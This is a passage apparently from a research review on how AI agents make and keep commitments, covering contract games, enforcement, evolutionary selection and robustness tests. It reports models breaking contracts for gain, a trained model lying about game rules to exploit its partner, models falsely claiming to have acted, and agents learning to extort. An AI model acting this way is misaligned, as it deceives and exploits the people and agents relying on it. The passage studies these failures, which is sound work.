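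GPT-5.6 Sol usually broke the contract by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. This is the last-round problem of repeated play, because the caterer cannot respond once it has nothing left to deliver. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 374 with a caterer that always complied and 366 with one that complied conditionally, so the caterer's threat to stop reduced its earnings by only 8. Both results are well above the 265 that a customer earns by never paying, so an agent can gain more from exploiting a partner if it keeps most of the contract than if it ignores it.

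Conditional compliance therefore needs support at the end of a contract. For example, the customer could deposit the final payment with a third party before the last delivery. Someone would then have to check that the food arrived, since a caterer sure of its money would be equally tempted to stop.

A deposit would help less with Gemini, whose breaches as a caterer came mostly from poor planning. The classifier attributed 66% of them to Gemini running out of ingredients or money, or not following its own plan. Across the models, however, breaches remained about as common when easier terms raised a careful caterer's chance of fulfilling the contract from 55% to 95%.

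The models were better at protecting themselves. When a partner broke the contract first, the models stopped complying at some point in at least 89% of games, though some were slow to react. When they played a caterer whose customer never paid, Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 on average, Gemini lost 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

How often some agents broke the contract also depended on what it was for. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one version of the catering game as a hotel cleaning contract and as an AI hosting contract, scaling up all the sums of money but keeping the incentives the same. Averaged over both roles and all three kinds of partner, Claude's rate of unprovoked breaches rose from 32% for catering to 44% for cleaning and 57% for hosting. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 63% and 70%, while Gemini's changed little. Designers should therefore test agents in the setting where they will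 work.

### Instructions to keep the contract

Sajja and colleagues also tested adding a sentence to the prompt. In one version, they told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it would not have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. These additions reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The lower figure is as good as could be expected, since the conditional complier also failed to fulfil 2.8% of contracts as a caterer.

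This reliability lowered the models' payoffs. With both sentences in the prompt, customers' payoffs fell towards those of the conditional complier, and caterers' payoffs fell well below that level. Much of the models' earlier advantage had come from breaking contracts.

This makes the instruction a weak commitment device. Whoever writes an agent's prompt usually benefits from the agent's breaches, so they have little reason to include the instruction. The agent's partner also can't rely on the instruction without seeing it. Similarly, the lawyers described by Kalai and colleagues deter defection only because each side knows which type the other has hired. A designer who controls all the prompts could add the instruction to every one. The warning about future contracts has a different limitation. No further games followed it, so it shows only that models respond to being told about a long-term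 relationship. A model that learned from experience that breaches had no later consequences might stop responding to the warning.

Keeping a contract is desirable only if the contract is worth having. In a separate test, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 contract negotiations with one another, but about 15% of the agreements left a party worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one of the least predictable environments, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. None of the contracts included a clause covering supply shortfalls. The models added such clauses when the prompt suggested them, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

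### Contracts in code, in ordinary language and in points

ContractSim has no enforcement, so it cannot show how much enforcement would help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares enforced and unenforced agreements in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a board of red, blue and green squares, paying one chip of the matching colour for each move. One player starts with 14 red chips and two green ones, and the other with 14 blue and two green. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise gets nothing. The prompt describes each player as selfish.

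In the main version, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves. When a payment falls due, the player that promised it can refuse and keep a chip worth 5 points. A player that has already secured its own route has little reason to pay. Wyse and colleagues then add one of three kinds of contract, which the players negotiate before anyone moves:

- **In code:** a judge model turns the negotiation into a list that states who pays for each square, and both players confirm it. The program then transfers the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
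- **In ordinary language:** the agreement stays in the form of a conversation. Before each move, the judge reads the conversation and decides whether the contract covers the move.
- **In points:** each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches its own goal. The program transfers the points, but nobody has to help with any particular move.

The experiment used six models from 2025, each playing against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Both players can finish alone on 20 of the boards, neither can on another 20, and only the stronger player can on the remaining 40.

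| Agreement | Both players finish | Joint reward, share of maximum | Both gain, where only one needs help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 60% | 77% | 0% |
| Contract in code | 79% | 89% | 6% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| Contract in points | 62% | 78% | 10% |

Contracts written in code made the largest difference. When both players needed help, both finished 79% of the time with a contract in code, 61% with promises alone, and 46% with a contract in ordinary language.

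A second version of the game suggests that enforcement explains part of the improvement. In it, players swap chips on the spot, so neither has to trust the other to hand over chips later. Contracts in code raised the share of these games in which both players finished from 65% to 71%. That gain of 6 percentage points was smaller than the 19-point gain when players had to rely on promises.

Writing contracts in code helped some models much more than others. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 43% to 76% for GPT-4.1, from 44% to 80% for Qwen3-235B, and from 26% to 68% for Qwen3-30B, but barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. How often each model broke its promises does not fully explain the difference, since Scout broke 53% of them and gained almost nothing from code, while GPT-4.1 broke 23% and gained a lot. Some models may have needed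 the contract more to plan their exchanges than to enforce them.

### Why stronger players gained so little

Where only one player needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. About half of these contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. If the stronger player's own route is already the shortest, an equal exchange costs it as many chips as it saves, so it has no reason to accept, and a more selfish agent would refuse. The stronger player could gain by asking its partner to pay for more squares than it paid for in return, but the models seldom found such a deal.

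Contracts in points make it easier to reward the stronger player. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, the stronger player asked for 20 points and settled for 18 while promising nothing itself. But points give a player a reason to help only if they are worth more than the chips it gives up. Where both players need help, each has to give up chips worth 10 points to cover two of its partner's moves. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed that each player promise the other 10 points, and called this fair. Leaving aside any help it got in return, a player that refused to help would lose only as much as it saved, so such a contract fails the deterrence condition.

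### Why ordinary language did worse than code

Contracts in ordinary language were about as generous as contracts in code. Where both players needed help, either kind covered about 2.6 of the four moves per game that the players needed between them, and the players had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 further trades per game and accepted 1.4 when the contract was in code, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 when it was in ordinary language. Models that declined to trade cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time when it was in ordinary language and 74% when it was in code. They seem to have overestimated how much the loosely worded contracts covered.

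Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate, with three errors among the 1,155 moves it approved. However, a check of approved moves cannot detect wrongful rejections, which could also have kept players from finishing.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the contract in code gave the players a short written summary to confirm and consult later. A summary in plain English might have prevented much of the confusion, so a fair test would include one. The results so far are better evidence for writing down exactly who owes what than for using code. Code is also easiest to write for a fixed board, where the players can list every square in advance. In a changing environment, a contract may need terms that a program cannot check.

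### Pairing reliable and unreliable partners

A model that keeps promises to copies of itself may be paired with one that breaks them. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on boards where both players needed help. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1 that came due, while GPT-4.1 kept 81 of its 109. Both models scored well without a contract.

Qwen3-30B kept only 6 of 133 commitments. When it moved first, it let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, reached its goal and then stopped paying. It averaged 52 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3. When GPT-4.1 moved first, Qwen3-30B mostly rejected its offers, and both scored close to zero. When code enforced the contracts, each model averaged between 47 and 65 points in either order. Enforcement therefore protected the more reliable model and also helped the unreliable one, whose promises its partner now had reason to accept.

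### Promises an agent cannot keep, and who may release it

Some promises fail even though the agent gains nothing by breaking them. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises that an agent has no means of keeping, such as a reminder for tomorrow from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They gave models 293 requests to do something later. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run, made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, was 4.4%, although it judged its own responses.

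In cases where no tool could have helped, the smaller models failed almost 50% less often if they were told when they would run. In a commitment system, the environment could check that an agent has the tools to do its part of a plan before putting the plan to a vote.

An agent also needs to know when a promise no longer binds it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines an assistant that promises one person in a group chat to do a task, which someone later tries to cancel. Only the person who received the promise, or someone authorised by that person or the operator, can release the assistant. Without a stated policy, two recent models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of cases respectively after an unauthorised colleague directly cancelled the task. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake, carrying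 out the task in 69% of cases after the right person had cancelled it, usually despite having acknowledged the cancellation.

A policy paragraph explaining who may cancel a task raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%, but smaller models still carried out cancelled tasks. Wei and colleagues tested five models with a written record of commitments, and four of them stopped carrying out cancelled tasks. Adding the record to the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49% to 83%.

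The same rule is stricter for a multilateral commitment. Each agent owes its part to all the others, so one member's cancellation should not release another unless the agreement says so. An agent that obeys whoever spoke last would let a single member undo a plan that everyone had accepted. The environment can prevent this by keeping its own record of the plan and requiring a new vote to cancel the plan.

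## Whether commitments survive when successful agents replace others

An agent that keeps its commitments may still disappear if other agents score higher. The people who run agents tend to adopt the ones that score best and drop the rest, so a population can change even if no agent learns anything. This process, called selection, is a harder test than play within one pair because a commitment has to do well against every kind of agent in the population, including those that exploit agents that keep their word.

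### How selection changes a population

The standard model of selection is the replicator equation. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, give it for a population with two types of agent, A and B:

ẋ = x(1 − x)(Wᴬ − Wᴮ).

Here x is A's share of the population, ẋ is the rate at which that share changes, and Wᴬ and Wᴮ are the average payoffs of the two types. The type with the higher average payoff increases its share.

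Suppose half the agents always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and half always defect. Cooperators earn −2 on average and defectors earn −1. Over a step of length 0.1, the cooperators' share changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.025, so it falls from 50% to 47.5%. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators whatever the shares are, so cooperators eventually die out.

Another version of the model replaces the cooperators with agents that agree to cooperate whenever their partner also agrees, and otherwise defect. If agreements are free and binding, these agents get −1 with each other and −2 with defectors, who always get −2. Their average payoff therefore exceeds the defectors' by x, their share of the population. The same step raises that share from 50% to 51.25%, but adds only about a thousandth of a percentage point when they start at 1%, because they seldom meet anyone who will agree.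 Selection favours binding agreements in this case, but very slowly while the agents that make them are rare.

### When commitments cost something to arrange

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies a population in which some agents propose a commitment before each game and pay a cost ε to arrange it. An agent that accepts and then defects must pay its partner compensation of δ. If an agent refuses the commitment, the two don't play and both get 0.

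The simulations use the Prisoner's Dilemma above with 2 added to every payoff, so mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. The table shows what happens when a proposer meets each type of agent.

| Partner | Proposer's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε/2 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 − ε | 1 |
| Free rider, which cooperates only if someone else arranges a deal | 1 − ε | 1 |
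| Fake committer, which accepts and then defects | −1 + δ − ε | 2 − δ |
| Defector, which refuses the deal | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues ask when proposers are risk-dominant, meaning that they earn more than a rival type when each makes up half of a large population. A single proposer is then more likely to take over a population of rivals than the reverse. Writing b for the benefit of cooperation to the partner and c for its cost to the cooperator, the payoffs give two conditions:

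- To beat free riders, ε must be less than 2(b − c)/3.
- To beat fake committers, δ must be more than c + 3ε/4.

In this game, b is 2 and c is 1, so arranging a deal must cost less than about 0.67. If it costs 0.25, compensation must exceed about 1.19. This exceeds the gain of 1 from breaking the deal because the proposer must also recover the arrangement cost, which the fake committer never pays. If breakers pay only some of the time, the average compensation must meet the condition, as with the penalties discussed earlier.

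In simulations with 100 agents, proposers were the most common type when the cost of arranging a deal was low. Raising the compensation beyond a certain level made little difference. Punishing defectors without a prior agreement required a much larger penalty, about 14, to produce as much cooperation at the same low cost. Punishment did better when the cost was high, since it also hurt free riders, who break no agreement and so owe no compensation.

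Sharing the cost also helps, because free riders lose their advantage if proposers refuse to play unless their partner pays half. The limit on ε rises to 2(b − c), or 2 in this game, and the payoffs imply that compensation needs to exceed only c + ε/4. A designer can therefore use a more expensive commitment device if every party pays an equal share.

Even when both conditions hold, proposers don't dominate the population permanently. Unconditional cooperators do slightly better than the proposers around them because they never pay to arrange a deal. As these cooperators spread, defectors can exploit them, and proposers then replace the defectors. Han and colleagues find that populations go through this cycle but spend most of their time dominated by proposers.

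### Free riders that help commitments spread

The 2013 analysis assumes that new types appear so rarely that one type takes over before the next arrives. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues drop this assumption and find that proposers and free riders can coexist. A rare free rider does better than the proposers around it, but free riders defect when they meet each other, so they do worse as they become common. The proposers' share settles at

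1 − (ε/2) / (b − c − ε/2).

With the payoffs above and a cost of 0.25, this is about 86%. Two free riders then meet in only 2% of games, so they do little harm.

The timing of the cost matters more. If proposers must pay before knowing whether their partner will accept, their share in the mixture falls to 75%. Universal defection also becomes stable, since a lone proposer among defectors pays 0.25 in every game and gains nothing.

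Free riders help proposers here. When nobody proposes, free riders earn the same as defectors, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once they make up more than a quarter of the population, a new proposer finds enough willing partners to cover its costs. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed free riders from the simulation, defectors took over. In repeated games, where one payment covers many rounds, proposers did not need this help, and free riders generally reduced cooperation.

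Designers can avoid much of this problem by letting agents find out who is willing to commit before anyone gives up payoff. The vote in the Markov commitment game does this, as long as making a proposal reduces an agent's payoff only slightly.

Agents can also reduce the cost of arranging commitments by proposing one only when they need it. In *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015), some agents first predict what their partner will do and propose a commitment only if they are unsure. This improved cooperation most when commitments had a high arrangement cost or compensation was low. Agents that trusted their predictions too readily lost out to defectors and free riders. *Words are not Wind* (2023) adds reputation to public commitments and finds that cooperation evolves in almost every case where the benefit exceeds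 the combined cost of cooperating and arranging the commitment.

Most of this work concerns pairs. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) extends the approach to groups that need to coordinate, but its group model omits fake committers for simplicity, on the view that including them would not change the results. The paper therefore does not test whether a multilateral commitment survives when fake committers are present.

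### When agents may decline to play

Agents can often leave after they agree to something. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) adds this option to the same payoffs. Two agents first decide whether to commit, and if both accept, each loses ε. They then cooperate, defect or leave. If either leaves, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation. Breaking the commitment carries no penalty.

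The exit option made agents slightly more willing to commit, but cooperation fell to nearly zero as soon as commitments had any cost. Agents left more often as the exit payoff rose. These results are a reason not to judge a system by how many agents commit, although the commitments in this version were weak by design.

Song and Han then had an institution reward agents for keeping their commitments, under one of two rules. The strict rule rewards only agents that commit and cooperate. The flexible rule also rewards agents that commit and then leave. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 was enough to make cooperation widespread under the strict rule. Even with that reward, a lone defector among cooperators would get 2 instead of 1.75, before subtracting the cost of committing. The simulations measure how often agents cooperate in the long run, so cooperation can be common without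 being an equilibrium.

The flexible rule produced less cooperation because an agent gets the same reward for leaving as for cooperating. Yet it sometimes led to higher total payoffs, excluding rewards, particularly when the exit payoff was high and the reward was 0.5 or less. Forcing agents to stay, as exit penalties in contracts can, may make them miss good outside opportunities. The strict rule regained its advantage in more cases when commitments cost more.

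An institution with limited money also has to choose between rewarding agents for joining and rewarding them for doing what they agreed to do. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) studies this choice in a game where two firms do best by adopting different technologies. When the institution used rewards in the version with larger gains from coordination, moving money from compliance to participation steadily reduced coordination. Rewards also worked better than punishments at every budget tested. But the same budget per agent may mean much higher spending under rewards, because an institution pays them whenever agents comply and rarely has to punish once most agents do.

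### Selection among language models

The agents in these models follow fixed rules that the researchers wrote. Tewolde and colleagues instead applied selection to language models in CoopEval, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without.

The models played four games in which self-interest leads to a poor outcome for everyone:

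- The Prisoner's Dilemma.
- A public goods game with three players and a benefit factor of 1.5.
- The traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers choose a price from 2 to 5 and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these games with versions that added repeated play, reputation, a mediator or a contract. With repeated play, the models kept the same partners, had an 80% chance of another round, and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In one version of the reputation games, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners.

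For mediators and contracts, every model designed a proposal. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. The full test covered every combination of models three times and involved more than 50,000 decisions.

### A theorem that covers all four mechanisms

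Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation in principle. Whenever a one-off game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, players with a mediator or a contract can reach the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repeated play and for the fuller version of reputation if another round is likely enough.

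The proof uses the same kind of strategy throughout. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, they all return to the original equilibrium. The mediator in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example works this way.

The contract in the proof makes each player pay every other player that cooperates. The payment is larger than anything a player could gain by changing the outcome, so cooperation becomes dominant, as with the payments described earlier. If everyone cooperates, the contract's payments cancel out. Each player therefore has reason to propose this contract, vote for it and accept it if the others do the same.

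That proviso matters because universal defection is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The guarantee for reputation also requires players to see the full history, including their partners' past partners. If players see only a limited history, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, and only when that history is long enough. The theorem does not distinguish much between the mechanisms, so it cannot be used to predict which will work best with real models.

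### Results before and after selection

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is universal defection and 100% is universal cooperation. The first two columns of figures average all four games, and the last covers only the three-player game.

| Mechanism | Before selection | After selection | Public goods game, before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | Not tested | 10% |
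| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested | 17% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% | 33% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 47% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | 88% |

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of a version of the replicator equation. If two models had equal shares and one earned 1 point more, its share would rise from 50% to about 52.5% in one step.

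Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but favoured them under repeated play, a mediator or a contract. GPT-4o, which cooperated most in the original games, lost ground under a mediator because it often failed to delegate, averaging 24% before selection, compared with more than 85% for Claude and both versions of Gemini. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, so their cooperation did not seem to depend on goodwill towards their partners.

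Repeated play gave the most surprising result, since nothing enforced cooperation. Mixed groups did much worse than the final population because some models were quick to defect, especially in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. As those models disappeared, the rest could cooperate without interruption.

A high score in a mixed population did not always last. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% before selection, which is possible because payments can give one player more than its share. Its average fell to 100% after selection removed the weaker models. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest. A designer who picks an agent by its current average score may therefore choose one that does badly once other designers choose the same way.

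Contracts had their largest advantage in the public goods game, the only one with more than two players. This supports the use of binding group agreements, but the game gives free riders little opportunity because, as in the earlier three-agent example, two contributors gain nothing by going ahead without the third. The earlier results with five and ten agents suggest that larger groups would be a harder test.

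### Why reputation did badly

Reputation failed largely because the models did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected, and the records did not restore cooperation. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time, so many records were bad from the start.

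Models cooperated less when they also saw their partners' past partners, even though the theorem relies on this information to tell unprovoked defection from justified punishment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shorter histories generally led to more cooperation. A simple label recording whether an agent broke a commitment might work better than a raw history, but Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with explicit norms to future work.

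The experiments did not test reputation under selection. Selection requires a payoff for each combination of models, and the reputation games did not provide one because the models changed partners every round.

### How proposals fared in the votes

Most proposals were good enough to support cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, delegating to the proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium for 80% to 89% of proposals. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because of weak proposals from GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.2.

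Contracts often did better than this. They made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did, in 94% of proposals for the public goods game and 81% for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because its players have different roles and payoffs. Claude's contracts succeeded in 83% of cases, and the other models' contracts in 50% to 67%.

A group needs only one good proposal, as long as it wins the vote. If two agents each independently design a sound contract 80% of the time, at least one contract is sound 96% of the time. In most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game.

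Players then accepted the winning contract unanimously even more often. They were less reliable with mediators, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning one. This explains why contracts did better in the mixed population and why the gap closed after selection. Mediators seem to require more understanding from each participant at the final step, but they are not necessarily worse for capable agents.

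Contracts can also confuse weaker models. In a separate game, mutual cooperation was already an equilibrium and the players only had to coordinate on it. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. A designer should check that a contract is needed before adding one.

### Defectors that selection could not produce

The replicator equation can change the shares of existing types but cannot create a new one, because a type with a share of zero stays at zero. CoopEval's simulation also reuses scores from games that the six models had already played, so the models could not adapt to the changing population, and no agent designed to exploit the survivors could enter it. Payoffs near 100% show that cooperation beat the kinds of defection found among these six models. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built or fine-tuned for these games to future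 work.

Cooperation can become vulnerable even while agents' payoffs stay the same. Suppose that some agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma stop cooperating for good after a defection, while others always cooperate. As long as nobody defects, both types earn −1 per round, so selection favours neither. With an 80% chance of another round, a new agent that always defects would average −1.6 per round against the first type and 0 against the second. It would earn more than either type once unconditional cooperators made up over 37.5% of the population. This resembles the cycle that Han and colleagues observed, which appeared because their simulations kept introducing new agents.

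An enforced contract keeps defectors from spreading by making defection unprofitable for everyone who signs. But if every contract on offer is fair, agents that approve anything do as well as agents that read the terms, and can spread. A new agent could then propose a contract that favours itself. If it were paired with an agent that approves anything, that partner would approve both its own fair contract and the unfair one. The new agent would approve only the unfair one, which would win the vote.

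## Testing whether a learned commitment will last

Selection only compares agents that already exist. An agreement that survives it may still fail when a new agent enters, when training continues, or when someone changes the rules. A designer can look for such failures with six tests, each changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

| Test | Hold fixed | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
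| Train an exploiter | The learned agents' policies | Returns of the new agent and its partners | The new agent earns more than it would by cooperating, or its partners earn less than they would without an agreement |
| Switch enforcement off | Policies and payoffs | How often agents do what they accepted | Cooperation collapses where people expected it to continue |
| Continue training | The game and its enforcement | How long cooperation lasts | Agents stop cooperating although the game is the same |
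| Change partners | Policies and payoffs | Agreement rates and returns in new pairings | Agents cooperate only with the partners they trained with |
| Change payoffs | Rules and partners | Votes before and after retraining | Agents keep a plan that now harms them, or drop one that still helps |
| Allow renegotiation | Payoffs and enforcement | How often agents carry out their threats | Agents cancel punishments, and defection rises |

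Zhu and colleagues report none of these as an experiment on DCL agents. They infer from the learned policies how an agent would treat one kind of hostile partner. They also train agents in several games, but from scratch each time, so the results don't show how agents with an existing agreement respond to new payoffs.

### Training an agent to exploit the others

For this test, a designer freezes the learned agents and trains a new agent against them to maximize only its own return. This is easier than the original training because freezing the other players turns a multi-agent problem into an ordinary single-agent one, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) explains for a program that plays Liar's Poker.

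Zhu and colleagues consider a hostile partner that always proposes defection. A DCL agent proposes to cooperate, sees that it would be the only one cooperating, and rejects the plan. Its fallback policy then defects, so both agents get −2, which is the best the DCL agent can get against a partner that always defects.

A designer could also train an exploiter to find mistakes. Suppose a DCL agent accepts exploitative plans with probability e and defects when there is no agreement. An exploiter that proposes defection then gets −2 + 2e on average, which beats the −1 from cooperating only if e is above one half. The DCL agent gets −2 − e, which is below its no-agreement payoff of −2 whenever e is above zero. The designer should therefore check both agents' returns. In the ten-agent public goods game, an exploiter could replace one of the eight contributors and withdraw. If the other seven still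 agreed, the group had not finished learning.

Agents that seem cooperative can still be exploited by a new agent trained against them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in a game about dividing coins. Each player receives a rock, paper or scissors hand, and the one with the winning hand values each coin ten times as much as the other does. Neither sees the other's hand, but they can talk to work out their values before proposing a split. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. The researchers also trained a new agent against agents that had been trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that encourages an agent to help its partner when its own recent results have been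 good. The new agent could not exploit them and learned to cooperate.

A trained exploiter may still be too easy an opponent. *Learning to Contest* (2026) measures how much a free rider can take from agents that share a resource, on a scale where 1 is a fair share and 6 means no protection. Against the best-trained agents, a learned exploiter reached only 1.2 when competition was fiercest. An agent that claimed the resource every time took more, because it never learned to back down. Tests should therefore include a few hand-written defectors that never back down.

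An agent with frozen parameters can still change its behaviour if it adapts during an episode, as language models do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against such a partner learned to extort it by exploiting how it adapted. Test episodes need to be long enough for the partner to adapt and the other agents to exploit it.

### Switching enforcement off

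DCL agents have no separate policy for acting after they accept a plan, because the environment acts for them. They therefore learn to make agreements but not to keep them. If the environment stopped acting for them, they would have to use their fallback policies, which ignore the plan and defect. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would end immediately, and each agent's payoff would fall from −1 to −2.

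This is acceptable if the device is reliable, though it need not be perfect. Suppose the device fails to bind an agent with probability f, and an unbound agent defects. Each agent then gets −1 − f on average from an agreement to cooperate, whether the failures are independent or affect both agents together. This is better than the −2 from mutual defection unless the device always fails.

However, if the device fails by releasing both agents, neither gets less than −2, but if it releases only one, the agent that is still bound gets −3. An agent that could release itself would do so every time, so the designer should also test whether agents can interfere with enforcement.

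### Letting training continue

An agreement can also break down just because the agents keep learning. The evidence on selection doesn't settle whether this will happen. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that a mechanism that works when agents copy successful behaviour may not work when they learn from their own experience.

In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) continue training agents that demonstrably cooperate. At regular intervals, the researchers pause learning and check whether the agents still cooperate. They count cooperation as lost after five failed checks in a row, so that one bad check does not decide the result.

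The focus is on agents that use one network both to choose actions and to estimate returns. In such agents, correcting an estimate can change behaviour as a side effect. The table shows how many of 60 runs lost cooperation in a game where two agents specialise in different goods and trade them.

| Training arrangement | Original rewards | Rewards multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to estimates can change the shared network | 30 | 60 |
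| Corrections cannot change the shared network | 2 | 4 |
| No learned estimates | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying every reward by 4 doesn't change the game's equilibria, so the additional failures must come from the learning process. Blocking the side effect prevented most of them, but this remedy doesn't work everywhere. In a small version of Cleanup, every run lost cooperation when the researchers used Adam, a common optimiser, even without learned estimates. With plain gradient steps, only the agents with a fully shared network and the largest rewards lost cooperation, in 11 of 20 runs.

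DCL keeps its value estimates and policies in separate networks, so it should avoid this side effect. There is some evidence that its agreements last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhu and colleagues gradually removed the exploration bonus. The bonus would have reached zero after 2,000 of the 10,000 iterations if it fell by the listed amount each time, and the agents went on to settle on cooperation. But these runs began with untrained agents and kept the same partners and settings throughout. A proper test would restart training from the finished agents and vary the optimiser, the learning rate and the scale of the rewards.

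### Equilibria and resting points of learning

These failures are possible because an equilibrium differs from a resting point of learning. In an equilibrium, no agent would earn more by changing its strategy alone. At a resting point, the learning rule no longer changes the agents' policies. A resting point is stable if the agents return to it after a small disturbance.

Agents can settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. For example, an agent that always accepts a bad plan may never discover that rejecting it would earn a higher reward. Agents can also fail to settle at an equilibrium, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so in equilibrium both choose at random. In a two-state version of this game,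 agents that learned without an exploration bonus circled around the equilibrium, and their behaviour became chaotic when they put enough weight on future rewards. Adding a small bonus made them converge.

The effect of the bonus is easiest to see in the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities, written ℓ. If D is the difference between the actions' values and η is the strength of the bonus, then

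dℓ/dt = D − ηℓ.

With the bonus, a preference built up in the past fades unless the preferred action is still worth more, whereas without it the preference remains until new evidence reverses it. Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration, no equilibrium in which agents use all their actions can attract every nearby policy. This doesn't rule out a stable agreement in DCL in which agents always propose and accept cooperation, because those agents don't use all their actions.

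Exploration can also remove a bad resting point. In another of their games, the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma until one of them defects. Both then earn nothing until the environment recovers, which has a 5% chance at each step. With a weak exploration bonus, about half of all starting policies led to cooperation, and the rest led to defection. With a moderate bonus, every starting policy that used both actions led to cooperation. A very strong bonus undermined cooperation by making the agents behave too randomly.

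A proof that a commitment system is in equilibrium therefore has to come with evidence about learning. A designer can disturb each agent's policy slightly, resume training, and see whether cooperation returns.

### How an unused threat could decay

Success itself might weaken an agreement. This argument is this reference's own, and the calculations simplify how DCL learns.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents agree to cooperate because they expect their partner to defect without an agreement. But the fallback policy learns only from failed votes. If every vote succeeds, the agents' rewards do not reinforce the threat to defect. That threat could weaken while agreement rates and returns still looked perfect.

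A policy that receives no updates stays the same, so something else has to move the fallback policy, and an exploration bonus could do so. Suppose the bonus has a strength of 0.001, the lowest value Zhu and colleagues use in their longer games, and applies at every step. The fallback policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma would then settle at about 2% cooperation if 0.4% of votes fail, at 27% if 0.1% fail, and at 50% if none fail. In their own Prisoner's Dilemma, the bonus falls to zero, so this drift should not occur.

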